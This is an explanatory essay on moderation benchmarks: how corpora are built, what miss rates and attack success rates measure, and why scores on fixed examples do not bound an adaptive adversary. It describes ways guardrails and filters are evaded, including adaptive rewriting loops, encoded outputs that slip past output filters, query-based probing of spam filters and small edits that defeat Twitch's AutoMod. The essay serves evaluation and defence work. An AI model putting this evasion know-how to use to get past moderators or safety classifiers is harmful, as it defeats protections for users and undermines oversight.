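# What moderation benchmarks built from known harm can show about deliberate evasion

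## What a moderation benchmark contains and what it measures

A moderation benchmark is a test for automated systems that decide whether to block a piece of content or let it pass. These systems, called *moderators*, include comment-section filters and the guardrail classifiers around AI models. Most benchmarks use a *corpus*, a fixed collection of labeled harmful and harmless items. The tester runs the moderator over the corpus and counts how often its decisions match the labels.

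That count describes how the moderator handled those particular items. It may also describe how the moderator would handle people trying to get past it, depending on what the items look like and how they were collected.

### Two settings

Online platforms are the older setting. Users post more comments, reviews and adverts than human staff could read, so a moderator screens them. The adversary on a platform writes for other people, so *evasion* there means deliberately changing harmful content so that it passes the moderator but readers still understand it. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 such texts from Chinese platforms for *EvoHarmBench*, all of which had passed moderation before users reported them. The evasion methods included homophones, broken-up characters, inserted symbols and coded expressions. Such changes can only go so far, because an advert for illegal gambling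 is useless to the advertiser if no reader recognises it.

In the newer setting, the moderator checks the requests users send to an AI model, the model's answers or both, and OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for each. A disguised request has to make sense to the target model, but not necessarily to a human reader. It usually has to get past the model as well as the moderator, because developers also train the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers defines *jailbreaks* as prompts that deliberately try to get round those refusals. Evasion in this setting includes both jailbreaks and getting past the classifiers. A request can pass the input classifier and still be refused by the model, or the model can comply and the output classifier can block its answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench* that a jailbroken model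 can give its answer in an encoded form that the output filter does not catch, so both safeguards fail.

In both settings the adversary needs a *harm-preserving rewrite*, a changed version of a harmful item that keeps its harmful meaning or use. How hard such a rewrite is to find depends on the *threat model*, a description of who the adversary is, what they want, what they can see and what resources they have. For example, a spammer who learns only that a post was removed knows much less about the classifier than a researcher who has a copy of it.

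### How a corpus comes together

Benchmark builders start with a policy and turn it into categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its own moderator. OpenAI chose five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), split several of them by severity, and also listed related but harmless content, such as sex education or hate speech that someone quotes in order to criticise it. The HarmBench team used GPT-4 to condense the use policies of four AI companies into one summary, which guided them in writing harmful requests by hand.

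A corpus can measure only the kinds of harm that its categories cover. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, two of which cover advice on illegal acts. The 2022 list had no category for such advice, so items that carry only the 2022 labels cannot be used to measure failures on it. This is an example of a *coverage gap*, which is a kind of harmful content, or a combination of harm and disguise, that a corpus lacks or barely contains.

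The builders then need examples, but harmful ones are rare. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At the second rate, finding a thousand examples would take nearly six million prompts. Markov and colleagues therefore used their existing moderation model to help choose which texts people would label for its training data. They took some texts at random, some with high scores and some on which the model was least certain. About 40% of these texts received at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. However, this method favours kinds of harm that the existing model already partly detects.

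When the OpenAI team found too few real examples, it had the language model GPT-3 write more from templates with slots for the narrator, the type of text and a word to include. The team found that repeated templates and phrases could lead a model to treat almost anything in a certain sentence pattern as hateful. In one check, the team deleted words from training examples for as long as the model's score stayed above 0.8, which shortened the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the shortened examples were unsafe text. The rest included stray punctuation and apparently memorised passages, and the team concluded that the model was not strong on typos and adversarial spellings.

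Cleaning narrows the collection further. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept only the first message of each chatbot conversation and dropped the few that were not in English. Both choices are reasonable, but keeping only first messages excludes any harmful request that someone spreads over several messages.

Then people, or models, label the items. Four researchers labelled ToxicChat, and on a trial batch of 720 prompts they agreed 96.11% of the time. OpenAI held regular sessions with its annotators to settle borderline cases, and it relabelled a whole group of suspect items whenever an audit found that more than 30% of a sample was wrong. These practices make labels more consistent, but they probably also favour items whose harm is obvious from the text, because labellers agree on those most easily. The HarmBench team also removed or altered requests that many people might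 make for innocent reasons. This keeps the labels clear, but attackers can exploit this kind of ambiguity. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, notes that real attackers present harmful requests as academic research, security assessments or fiction.

A corpus made this way contains mostly *known-shape harm*, meaning harmful content whose wording, format or disguise resembles examples someone has already collected.

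### What the scores count

Most moderators produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and block content that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful content but also more harmless content. The table below uses invented counts to illustrate the usual measures at a fixed threshold. Its last row is a separate trial in which attackers submit 200 rewrites of harmful items.

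| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items in the corpus | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless items in the corpus | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Attack attempts | 140 | 60 (45 still harmful) | 200 |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the moderator passes, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. *Recall* is one minus the miss rate, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the moderator blocks, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get past the defence and still achieve the harm, here 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. Another 15 attempts passed but do not count because they had lost their harmful content.

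Researchers also report *precision*, the share of blocked items that were harmful (180 out of 220 in the corpus, about 82%), and F1, which combines precision and recall in a single figure. OpenAI often reports the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC, which summarises performance over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. Suppose the moderator in the table screened a million prompts, of which 400 (0.04%) involved self-harm. It would block 360 of those and nearly 50,000 harmless prompts, so its precision would be below 1%. Precision measured on a corpus in which one item in five is harmful would be much higher and would not reveal this.

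Attack success rates need the most care, because each study decides for itself what success is. For N attempts x₁ to x_N at eliciting a behaviour y from a model, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c equals 1 if a classifier judges that the answer shows the behaviour, and 0 otherwise. An answer with faulty code still counts if the model clearly attempted the task. In Jian and colleagues' measure, a rewrite has to pass the moderator and a separate model has to rate its harmful intent as still recognisable, at 0.5 or more. Even a technical setting can shift the figure. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the model's answer changed the rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods that searched the answer for set phrases. Rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable as they stand.

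### Four corpora

The Jigsaw toxic comment data are comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing, labelled by majority vote for toxicity and five subtypes, such as threats and insults. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released the data for a public competition. According to the summary on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, it was responding to abuse that drives people out of online discussion.

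OpenAI's moderation evaluation set is much smaller, with 1,680 samples in Hugging Face's copy, *openai-moderation-api-evaluation*. The texts come from a public web crawl and from language models. OpenAI released the set in August 2022 with its free moderation service. It had decided that it could not, for privacy and legal reasons, share test items from its own traffic.

ToxicChat contains 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot in March and April 2023. Its makers wanted to know whether moderation tools built on social media posts would work on conversations with an AI model. They labelled 7.10% of the prompts as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaking attempts.

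HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. Its purpose was to compare automated attacks on AI models with one another, and to compare how well the models refuse. Its entries therefore describe what an attacker wants to obtain, and attack methods generate the prompts. The first evaluation ran 18 such methods against 33 models.

### What a fixed corpus does well

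Because the items in a fixed corpus stay the same, a change in the score must come from a change in the moderator or its settings, which makes the corpus good for catching regressions. Markov and colleagues tried a training method meant to help their model apply what it learned from public text to OpenAI's own traffic. When the training data already included plenty of labelled traffic, AUPRC on a fixed validation set rose slightly for self-harm, from 0.621 to 0.632, but fell for hate, from 0.843 to 0.818. The drop would have been easy to overlook if the validation set had changed between tests.

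A shared corpus also lets researchers compare systems on common kinds of harm. In its 2025 report, OpenAI reported an F1 of 82.9% for both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard on the 2022 evaluation set, compared with 79.8% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking scored higher, at 81.0% compared with 79.3% and 79.9% for the safeguard models. The systems therefore seem to perform similarly on this sort of material.

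Such comparisons favour moderators whose definitions match the corpus's. OpenAI's 2022 moderator beat Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, on OpenAI's own test set and lost to it on Jigsaw's toxicity labels, as Markov and colleagues had expected. *Contamination*, an overlap between a benchmark's items and a moderator's training data, distorts the comparison more seriously. The OpenAI team trained on part of the Jigsaw data, but only on items that did not overlap with the test set.

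A benchmark needs harmless items to measure overblocking, because without them a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. A moderator can also do well on harmless items by blocking too little. In Young's comparison of ten guardrail models, the LlamaGuard family allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts were ordinary conversations, which are fairly easy for a moderator to allow correctly. A corpus measures overblocking better if it includes harmless text close to the policy line, such as medical writing about sex.

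Fixed test sets become less useful as models improve. OpenAI announced in the same 2025 report that it would stop publishing its standard test of how models answer forbidden requests, because recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to show progress. In the category of non-violent illegal activity, the larger safeguard model, used as a chatbot, scored 0.991 on that test and 0.674 on a newer set closer to real conversations.

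### Variation, evasion and two kinds of test

People express harm in many ways without trying to hide it. They misspell words, use dialect, or ask a chatbot a question where on social media they would have posted an insult. This ordinary variation alone can cause a moderator to miss harmful text. At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and Perspective caught 2.7%, though most of the toxic prompts were not jailbreaks. A modest classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on half of their own data caught 68.7% of the toxic prompts in the other half, so training on new examples from the same source greatly improved detection. In deliberate evasion, someone chooses wording because it gets past the moderator, and can change it again after the moderator has learned from earlier examples.

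Tests can be static or adaptive. In a *static test*, the items are fixed before anyone tries the moderator, though they may still contain disguises. OpenAI's 2025 report includes a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, and HateCheck, a hand-built set of hate speech cases, deliberately varies the form of the harm. In an *adaptive test*, the attack changes in response to the moderator. Jian and colleagues sort their texts into 229 groups with similar intent and similar disguises. Each group is close to what security researchers would call an *attack family*, a set of evasions that work in the same general way. For each group, one model rewrites the texts, the moderator judges them, and another model uses the failures to propose a better strategy, for up to twelve rounds. The number of rounds is part of the *attack budget*, the queries, time, money or skill that a test allows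 the attacker.

Testers can use HarmBench for either kind of test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as going beyond static evaluation, which is true of its attack methods that search for a prompt against the particular target. Other methods in the suite reuse jailbreaks that people wrote earlier or make the request directly. A tester who gives a moderator the 400 text behaviours unchanged is running a static test on undisguised requests.

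## Why a high score on fixed examples does not limit what an adversary can do

Running HarmBench's 400 plain requests through a moderator measures the share of them it blocks. An adversary usually wants to get one particular harmful item through, and can keep changing it until it passes or they give up. The adversary's chance of success follows a different formula from the block rate, and a high block rate sets no limit on it.

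### The average and the worst case

Call D the distribution that the corpus items come from, meaning the mix of topics, wordings and formats that the builders' sources and choices tend to produce. For a harmful item x, let g(x) be 1 if the moderator passes it and 0 if the moderator blocks it. The average miss rate is then

M = E[g(x)], for x drawn from D,

where E stands for the average over all such draws. The miss rate on a corpus is an estimate of M.

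For the worst case, let R(x, B) be the set of harm-preserving rewrites of x that an adversary can produce within an attack budget B, including x itself. The worst-case miss rate is

W = E[max g(x′) over all x′ in R(x, B)], for x drawn from D.

The maximum is 1 if any rewrite passes, so W is the share of harmful items for which the adversary can make at least one rewrite that passes. If the adversary can make 10,000 rewrites of an item and the moderator blocks 9,999 of them, the item still counts as a miss.

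Machine-learning researchers call this kind of quantity *adversarial risk*. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the average, over inputs, of the greatest loss a model suffers in a small neighbourhood of each input. The paper's experiments used images, where a small enough change to the pixels leaves the content the same. Text has no equally convenient measure of distance, because changing one word can remove the harm while a complete paraphrase can keep it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the size of a change may not matter in malware detection either, where the altered program only has to keep its malicious behaviour. The set R(x, B) follows the same rule.

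W can never be lower than M, because R(x, B) includes the original item. A moderator that misses 30% of untouched items will therefore miss at least 30% of them when someone is trying to evade it. A good corpus score does not limit how many items a moderator can miss under evasion, because W can be anywhere from M to 100%.

W is also much harder to measure. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, as Carlini and colleagues note, but finding the maximum means searching a set of rewrites far too large to list. Testers instead run a particular attack and report the result. Uesato and colleagues show that this result can only understate the true risk, because the attack may miss inputs that would have worked. They call the shortfall the model's *obscurity* to that attack, and with stronger attacks they cut the accuracy of several published image defences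 to near zero. A corpus with ready-made jailbreaks also understates the risk, because it contains only a few rewrites of each request.

### Two moderators with the same score

Two moderators could each miss 20 of the 1,000 harmful items in a corpus, giving both a recall of 98%. The first blocks any text that contains a phrase from a long list, which its developers compiled from similar material, and 980 of the items contain a listed phrase. The second classifies text by its meaning, regardless of wording, and misses 20 items because its developers defined harmful content slightly differently from the people who labelled the corpus.

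Now suppose an adversary can reword every listed phrase without changing the meaning. The phrase matcher misses all 1,000 items, so its worst-case miss rate is 100%. Because the meaning is unchanged, the second moderator treats each rewrite as it treated the original, and its worst-case miss rate is still 2%.

A larger corpus would not help the tester choose between the two moderators. Another 100,000 items from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the same 2% for both. The moderators differ only on texts that D rarely or never produces, so the tester has to try some of those texts to see the difference.

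Both moderators are extreme cases. A real classifier learns whatever features separate the harmful from the harmless examples in its training data, and some of those features have more to do with wording than with meaning. The corpus score does not measure how much the classifier relies on wording and how much on meaning.

### Spam filters

Researchers met this problem in email long before AI chatbots. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, observed that researchers generally treated spam detection as a static text classification problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, dropped the usual assumption that the data arise independently of the classifier. A later paper, *Adversarial classification* (2018), calls their approach pioneering.

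Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the adversary gains something whenever a spam message gets through and incurs a cost for each change to the message. The adversary therefore looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get the message past the filter, and makes them only if their total cost is less than the gain. This cost limits the changes, as the budget B does in the formula above.

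The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, the standard choice at the time. It weights each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total is too high. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, it does this regardless of what the words mean. In that respect it closely resembles the phrase matcher.

They tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. At the setting that blocked mail most readily, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, or about 20%. It missed all 481 when the simulated adversary could add up to 20 words to a message, and 408 when the adversary could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms. It wrongly blocked two legitimate messages in each case. The three tests used the same filter and the same original messages, and differed only in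 what the adversary could do.

A second filter, which accounted for the adversary's likely changes, did much better, missing 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. However, it relied on knowing the adversary's costs and strategy, and the adversary knew everything about the original filter. In a longer version of the game, where the two sides took turns responding, they never reached a stable result. Words that helped spam get through in one round stopped helping in the next and then became useful again.

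Retraining on newer mail does not remove the problem. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods for handling *concept drift*, a gradual change in the data, account for changes over time but not for changes made in response to the classifier. Spammers change their messages because of what the filter blocks.

### What 20 misses in 1,000 can support

If a moderation system misses 20 of the 1,000 harmful items in a corpus, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples, provided that the items are drawn independently from the distribution the rate describes. Here that distribution is D, so the interval applies to M and has no bearing on W.

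A perfect score leaves some uncertainty too. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that a moderator blocks all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With zero misses in 1,000 items, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 0.3%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests of AI models. If a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still give no harmful answers on 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Common failures are easier to detect. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. A corpus of ordinary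 size can therefore rule out frequent failures on material like its own, which is useful to know before releasing a moderator.

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. But that rarity offers little protection against an adversary who can work out where to look.

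The calculations also assume that each item adds independent information. Builders often write many items from one template or paraphrase the same example, so the moderator tends to get whole groups right or wrong. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 1,000 items carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The interval around a 2% miss rate widens to roughly 0.9% to 4.3%, though Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate.

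A larger or more varied sample would narrow the interval, but the interval would still apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Kaur shows why with a simple construction. Suppose all of a system's failures occur in one region of possible inputs. Suppose also that inputs from that region are very rare in the test distribution but make up nearly all inputs in deployment. The system would then look nearly perfect in testing and fail nearly all the time in use. Zero failures in the test therefore puts no upper bound on failures in deployment unless a further assumption connects the two distributions. Good–Turing estimates, which use items seen only once to gauge how much a sample has missed, also assume that future items come from the same source.

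A classifier's recall, the share of violations it catches, depends on the material used to test it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guardrail classifier from Meta, and found that it caught 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of instructions planted to make AI agents misuse their tools. The false-positive rates were almost the same, at 9% and 10%. The classifier had been trained mainly on harmful content, and that training carried over only partly to detecting agents that break their rules.

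### Repeated attempts and feedback

Suppose each attempt to get past a moderator has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A 2% miss rate should not be very discouraging to someone who can keep trying. However, real attempts are not independent, in two ways that push the 64% figure in opposite directions.

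Attempts on the same item tend to succeed or fail together. A moderator with fixed settings will normally give the same text the same score each time it is submitted, and small rewrites often get the same result too. For the imagined moderator that reads meaning, 50 rewrites of each item would still get only 2% of the items through. Less extremely, half the items might have no chance of passing while the other half have a 4% chance per attempt. A single attempt would still succeed 2% of the time on average, but 50 attempts per item would get about 44% of the items through. Whenever the chances differ between items, blind repetition gets fewer items through than the simple calculation predicts.

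In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answers to 100 harmful prompts many times, varying the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across the prompts changed greatly. Two settings could therefore have the same average success rate for one attempt but quite different rates after many. Published attack success rates are also harder to compare because some count single attempts and others count the best of several.

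An adversary who learns from each rejection can choose a better rewrite next time, so the chance of success may rise well above 2%. Suppose a text must have ten features set correctly to pass, and each feature has two options. A blind guess has one chance in 1,024 of passing. But if the moderator returned a score that improved with every correct feature, the adversary could test the features one at a time and find a passing text in about ten attempts.

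Most moderators reveal less than that. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked what an adversary could learn from the bare verdict, blocked or passed. They regarded the complete knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed as unrealistic, and replaced it with an adversary who sends messages to a test account and sees which ones the filter blocks. The adversary starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and wants the cheapest version of their own message that will get through. Lowd and Meek define the cost of that version, the *minimal adversarial cost*, as

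MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0,

where c(x) = 0 means that the filter c passes x, and a(x) is the cost of using x in place of the message the adversary would have liked to send. In the terms used earlier, an item counts towards W if its minimal adversarial cost is within the budget. The formula contains no distribution over messages at all. It gives the price of the best evasion, however unusual the resulting message would be in ordinary mail.

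Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. A program then tried to get messages past the filters by adding or disguising words, with each word counted as one change. Using a dictionary of 23,000 words, it needed a median of 23 changes to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights. The median number of queries was about 261,000 for the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 for the maximum entropy filter. With shorter lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, but the messages needed somewhat more changes. More than half of the evasions used at most 17% more changes than the true minimum, and none used over 50% more.

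These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the program never found a usable starting point. The filters also stayed the same throughout, and an operator might notice 100,000 test messages. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone with knowledge of the field could succeed with far fewer queries. Their results show that limiting queries or hiding scores can make evasion harder even if an easy way to evade the filter exists.

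If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, they count as one trial in Kaur's terms. Treating them as 100 independent failed attacks would greatly exaggerate how much the test showed about the defence.

### When a small share of harm is evasive

An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of harmful content on a service is evasive and the moderator misses 80% of it. The other 95% is straightforward, and the moderator misses 2% of that. The total miss rate is

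0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059,

or 5.9%. About two thirds of the misses (0.040 out of 0.059) come from the evasive 5%.

A corpus may contain a much smaller share of evasive content. At 0.5%, the expected miss rate would be about 2.4%, or 24 misses in 1,000 items, which is hard to distinguish from the 20 expected with no evasive content. The tester would notice the problem only after reporting evasive items separately, and there would be only about five of them, too few to measure the 80% miss rate with any confidence.

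The evasive share of content can also change after the moderator goes into use. As it blocks more straightforward content, some people will stop posting it and others will start to disguise it. If the evasive share grew from 5% to 20%, the total miss rate would rise to 17.6%, even though the miss rate on each type of content stayed the same. Reweighting a corpus to match last month's traffic corrects the average for last month, but doesn't account for how people will change what they post in response to the moderator.

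### A leaderboard of fixed prompts

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ranked AI models on its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard by their responses to 1,000 human-written prompts. The leaderboard tested whole models, so it measured refusals rather than the performance of a separate moderator, but the same question applies about what a count of failures means. Scale AI marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025.

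For Scale AI's test, ten full-time *red teamers*, people who try to make a system misbehave, wrote prompts using tactics that ranged from plain requests to fictional framings and appeals to authority. Two people reviewed each answer, and three specialists had to agree before a response counted as highly harmful. The company ranked models by the number of such responses, from 8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 67 for GPT-4o. Based on its measurements, it described models with fewer violations as "more robust against adversarial actors".

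GPT-4 Turbo Preview had 20 violations, the same count as in the example above, with a stated margin of plus or minus 11. The upper end, 31 in 1,000, matches the top of the interval calculated earlier. The six best models had between 8 and 20 violations, and their margins all overlapped, so much of their order was uncertain even for prompts of this kind.

A bigger difficulty with calling a model "robust" is that the violation count doesn't measure how the model responds when an adversary revises a refused prompt. The red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without any particular model in mind, so that the set would not favour one architecture. This made the comparison fairer, but it left out an adversary's first step, which is to look at how the target responds. Every prompt was a single message, and nobody revised it after a refusal. A model with 8 violations might have given way to a slight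 variation on hundreds of the other prompts, while a model with 20 might have refused every variation.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on three choices: what counts as success, which harmful goals the tester samples, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Scale AI documented the first two in detail. As for the third, its attackers mostly worked without seeing the target model and had one attempt per prompt. The leaderboard gave a reasonable estimate of how often the models failed under those conditions. To claim that it measured robustness against adversarial actors in general, Scale AI would have needed evidence that the models rank in roughly the same order when attackers can adapt to them.

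### Objection: most harm is not adversarial

People who post abuse or ask an AI model for something dangerous often don't try to hide it. If nearly all harmful content is undisguised, an operator who wants to reduce total harm should care mainly about average performance, and a corpus drawn from real traffic measures that well.

The objection has some force, but even a small evasive share weakens it. With the miss rates in the example above, evasive content accounts for more than half of all misses once it exceeds about 2.4% of harmful content. In ToxicChat, 1.75% of prompts were jailbreak attempts and 7.10% were toxic. If only one in ten of those jailbreaks was also toxic, evasive prompts would make up about 2.5% of the toxic ones. The ToxicChat data comes from one public demonstration, whose users may have been unusually keen to experiment, so it shows only that the share need not be negligible.

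To support the objection, an operator would need a random sample of traffic that includes content the moderator passed. Logs of blocked content leave out successful evasion, and user reports leave out content its audience welcomed. Reviewers who can recognise disguises would then have to label each harmful item as evasive or straightforward. The operator would have to repeat this after each major change to the moderator, in case people had adapted to it. This would be expensive because harm is rare in a random sample.

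Public data cannot currently show how well benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would allow the same comparison for attacks.

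Even good evidence on how often a filter fails would not show how serious each failure is. A platform that removes insults can accept a few more misses if the total number of insults falls. When a request could help someone cause mass casualties, a single success may matter more than thousands of blocked attempts, and the people most determined to succeed are also the most likely to disguise their requests.

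### Objection: a moderator that has learned meaning will generalise

This objection is correct in principle, as the second imagined moderator shows. If a moderator's decisions depend only on meaning, a rewrite that preserves the harm cannot change them, and the moderator's average and worst-case miss rates are equal. Modern language models can recognize paraphrases far better than a naive Bayes filter, so a moderator built on a language model might come fairly close to this.

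A moderator's score on a corpus is the same whether or not it has learned what the messages mean. Good results on a new corpus would be only slightly better evidence. Dalvi and colleagues trained their filters on one email collection and tested them on another, and performance fell only marginally. Yet an ordinary filter of the same kind missed every spam message once their adversary could add words. Its performance on new mail from people who were not reacting to it was little evidence of how it would perform against someone who was.

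Newer guardrails do not always generalise even to new prompts, which is easier than withstanding an adversary who adapts to them. Young found a gap of 57.2 percentage points between performance on public benchmark prompts and on new ones. The cause could be contamination, or training that fitted the moderator too closely to the style of the benchmarks. In either case, the failure to generalise did not show in the benchmark score. Some developers train on a wide variety of attacks, hoping the defence will extend to unseen ones, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke several such defences with attacks designed to adapt to them.

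A moderator also has to detect harmful content in every form that the intended audience can follow. It may classify plain English perfectly and still miss a request in a language or encoding that the target model can process but the moderator cannot. This is a particular concern when the moderator is much smaller than the model it protects.

Better evidence would start with groups of texts that have the same harmful meaning in different forms, together with harmless texts in the same forms. A moderator that has learned meaning should decide consistently within each group without blocking everything unusual. Kaur recommends reporting this consistency, along with the difference in attack success between known attack families and families held back from training. A small difference would support the claim that the moderator has learned meaning, especially if the held-back families worked in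 different ways.

To get evidence that a moderator resists evasion, a tester would need to attack it directly and fail. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a *negative goal*, because a defence is fully effective only if no attack can get past it, and testers can never try every attack. How much a failed attack shows depends on how good the attack was. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a complete attack campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so a failure is nine times as likely with a strong system as with a weak one. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of strong systems, a failure is only one and a half times as likely with a strong system. Testers can estimate the success rate against weak systems by running the same campaign against a moderator with a known weakness. Without that check, they cannot tell whether a failed attack reflects a strong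 moderator or a poor attack.

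## How collections come to hold mostly recognisable harm

A corpus would be better evidence about evasion if much of its harmful content came in unfamiliar forms. Some of the usual ways of building a corpus keep such content out. Content that was unfamiliar when collected can also become familiar after publication, as moderators train on it and its language ages.

### Harm that existing filters miss

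A platform can find harmful content most easily in the log of what its moderator has blocked, but that log leaves out everything that got past the moderator. User reports add some of that missing content, as they did for *EvoHarmBench*.

In the earlier example, the moderator missed 80% of evasive content and 2% of other harmful content. Out of 1,000 harmful items, 50 would be evasive, and the moderator would block 10 of those and 931 of the other 950. A corpus drawn from the blocked items would be about 1% evasive. A new moderator with the same two miss rates would miss 2.8% of that corpus, but 5.9% of the harmful content on the service. If developers also train the new moderator on the blocked items, few of its training examples will be evasive, and its own log will contain few evasive items too.

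The size of the bias on a real service depends on how unevenly the moderator performs across kinds of harm. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, measured this for AutoMod, the live-streaming site Twitch's tool for holding back unwanted chat messages. They used bots to send more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private channels, where nobody outside the team would see them. Other bots recorded which comments appeared in the chat and received Twitch's notices about the ones AutoMod had held. For the main test, the team set AutoMod's filters for discriminatory content to maximum.

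AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. Its recall varied widely between datasets, from 41% on DynaHate, whose hateful comments people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, to 19% on SBIC, a collection of real online posts, and only 6% and 7% on two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. If a service received equal numbers of hateful messages resembling DynaHate's and the implicit sets', then at these rates about 85% of the hateful messages in its log of blocked content would resemble DynaHate's.

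The missed comments were detectable. When Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models, each model caught roughly 70% or more of the hateful comments in a comparison test. But the datasets were already public, so some models may have trained on them.

The SBIC results also suggest that builders who leave disputed items out of a corpus will tend to lose the harm that moderators find hardest to detect. The 19% figure counts only posts that every annotator rated as offensive. When the team included posts on which annotators disagreed, AutoMod's recall fell further, though some of those posts may not have broken Twitch's rules.

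### Keyword searches

A researcher who finds too little harm in a random sample can search a platform using a list of slurs or other words associated with harm. Every result will contain at least one word from the list, in a spelling that the search matches. Harm expressed in other words or spellings will be missing from the corpus, and a simple filter using the same list would have perfect recall on that corpus.

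The choice of harmless items can make this worse. If they come from the same search as the harmful items, they will include news reports, quotations and friendly uses of the same words, so a moderator has to use context to tell the two groups apart. If they come from a random sample, hardly any will contain the listed words, and a classifier trained on the corpus could do very well by learning only those words.

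AutoMod seems to rely on swear words and slurs. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, and found none in 89.8% of them. They then took 110 missed SBIC comments that contained no slurs and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110, although the originals were also hateful. The rise from zero to 100% is larger than it would be for typical hateful comments, because the team chose only comments that AutoMod had missed.

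AutoMod also blocked harmless uses of sensitive terms. The team had GPT-4o write sentences that used 20 such phrases in educational or empowering ways, which Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the maximum. In a separate test of 50 offensive phrases, some types of small edits cut its recall from 100% to 4%, though it still caught nearly all the altered forms of a few very common slurs.

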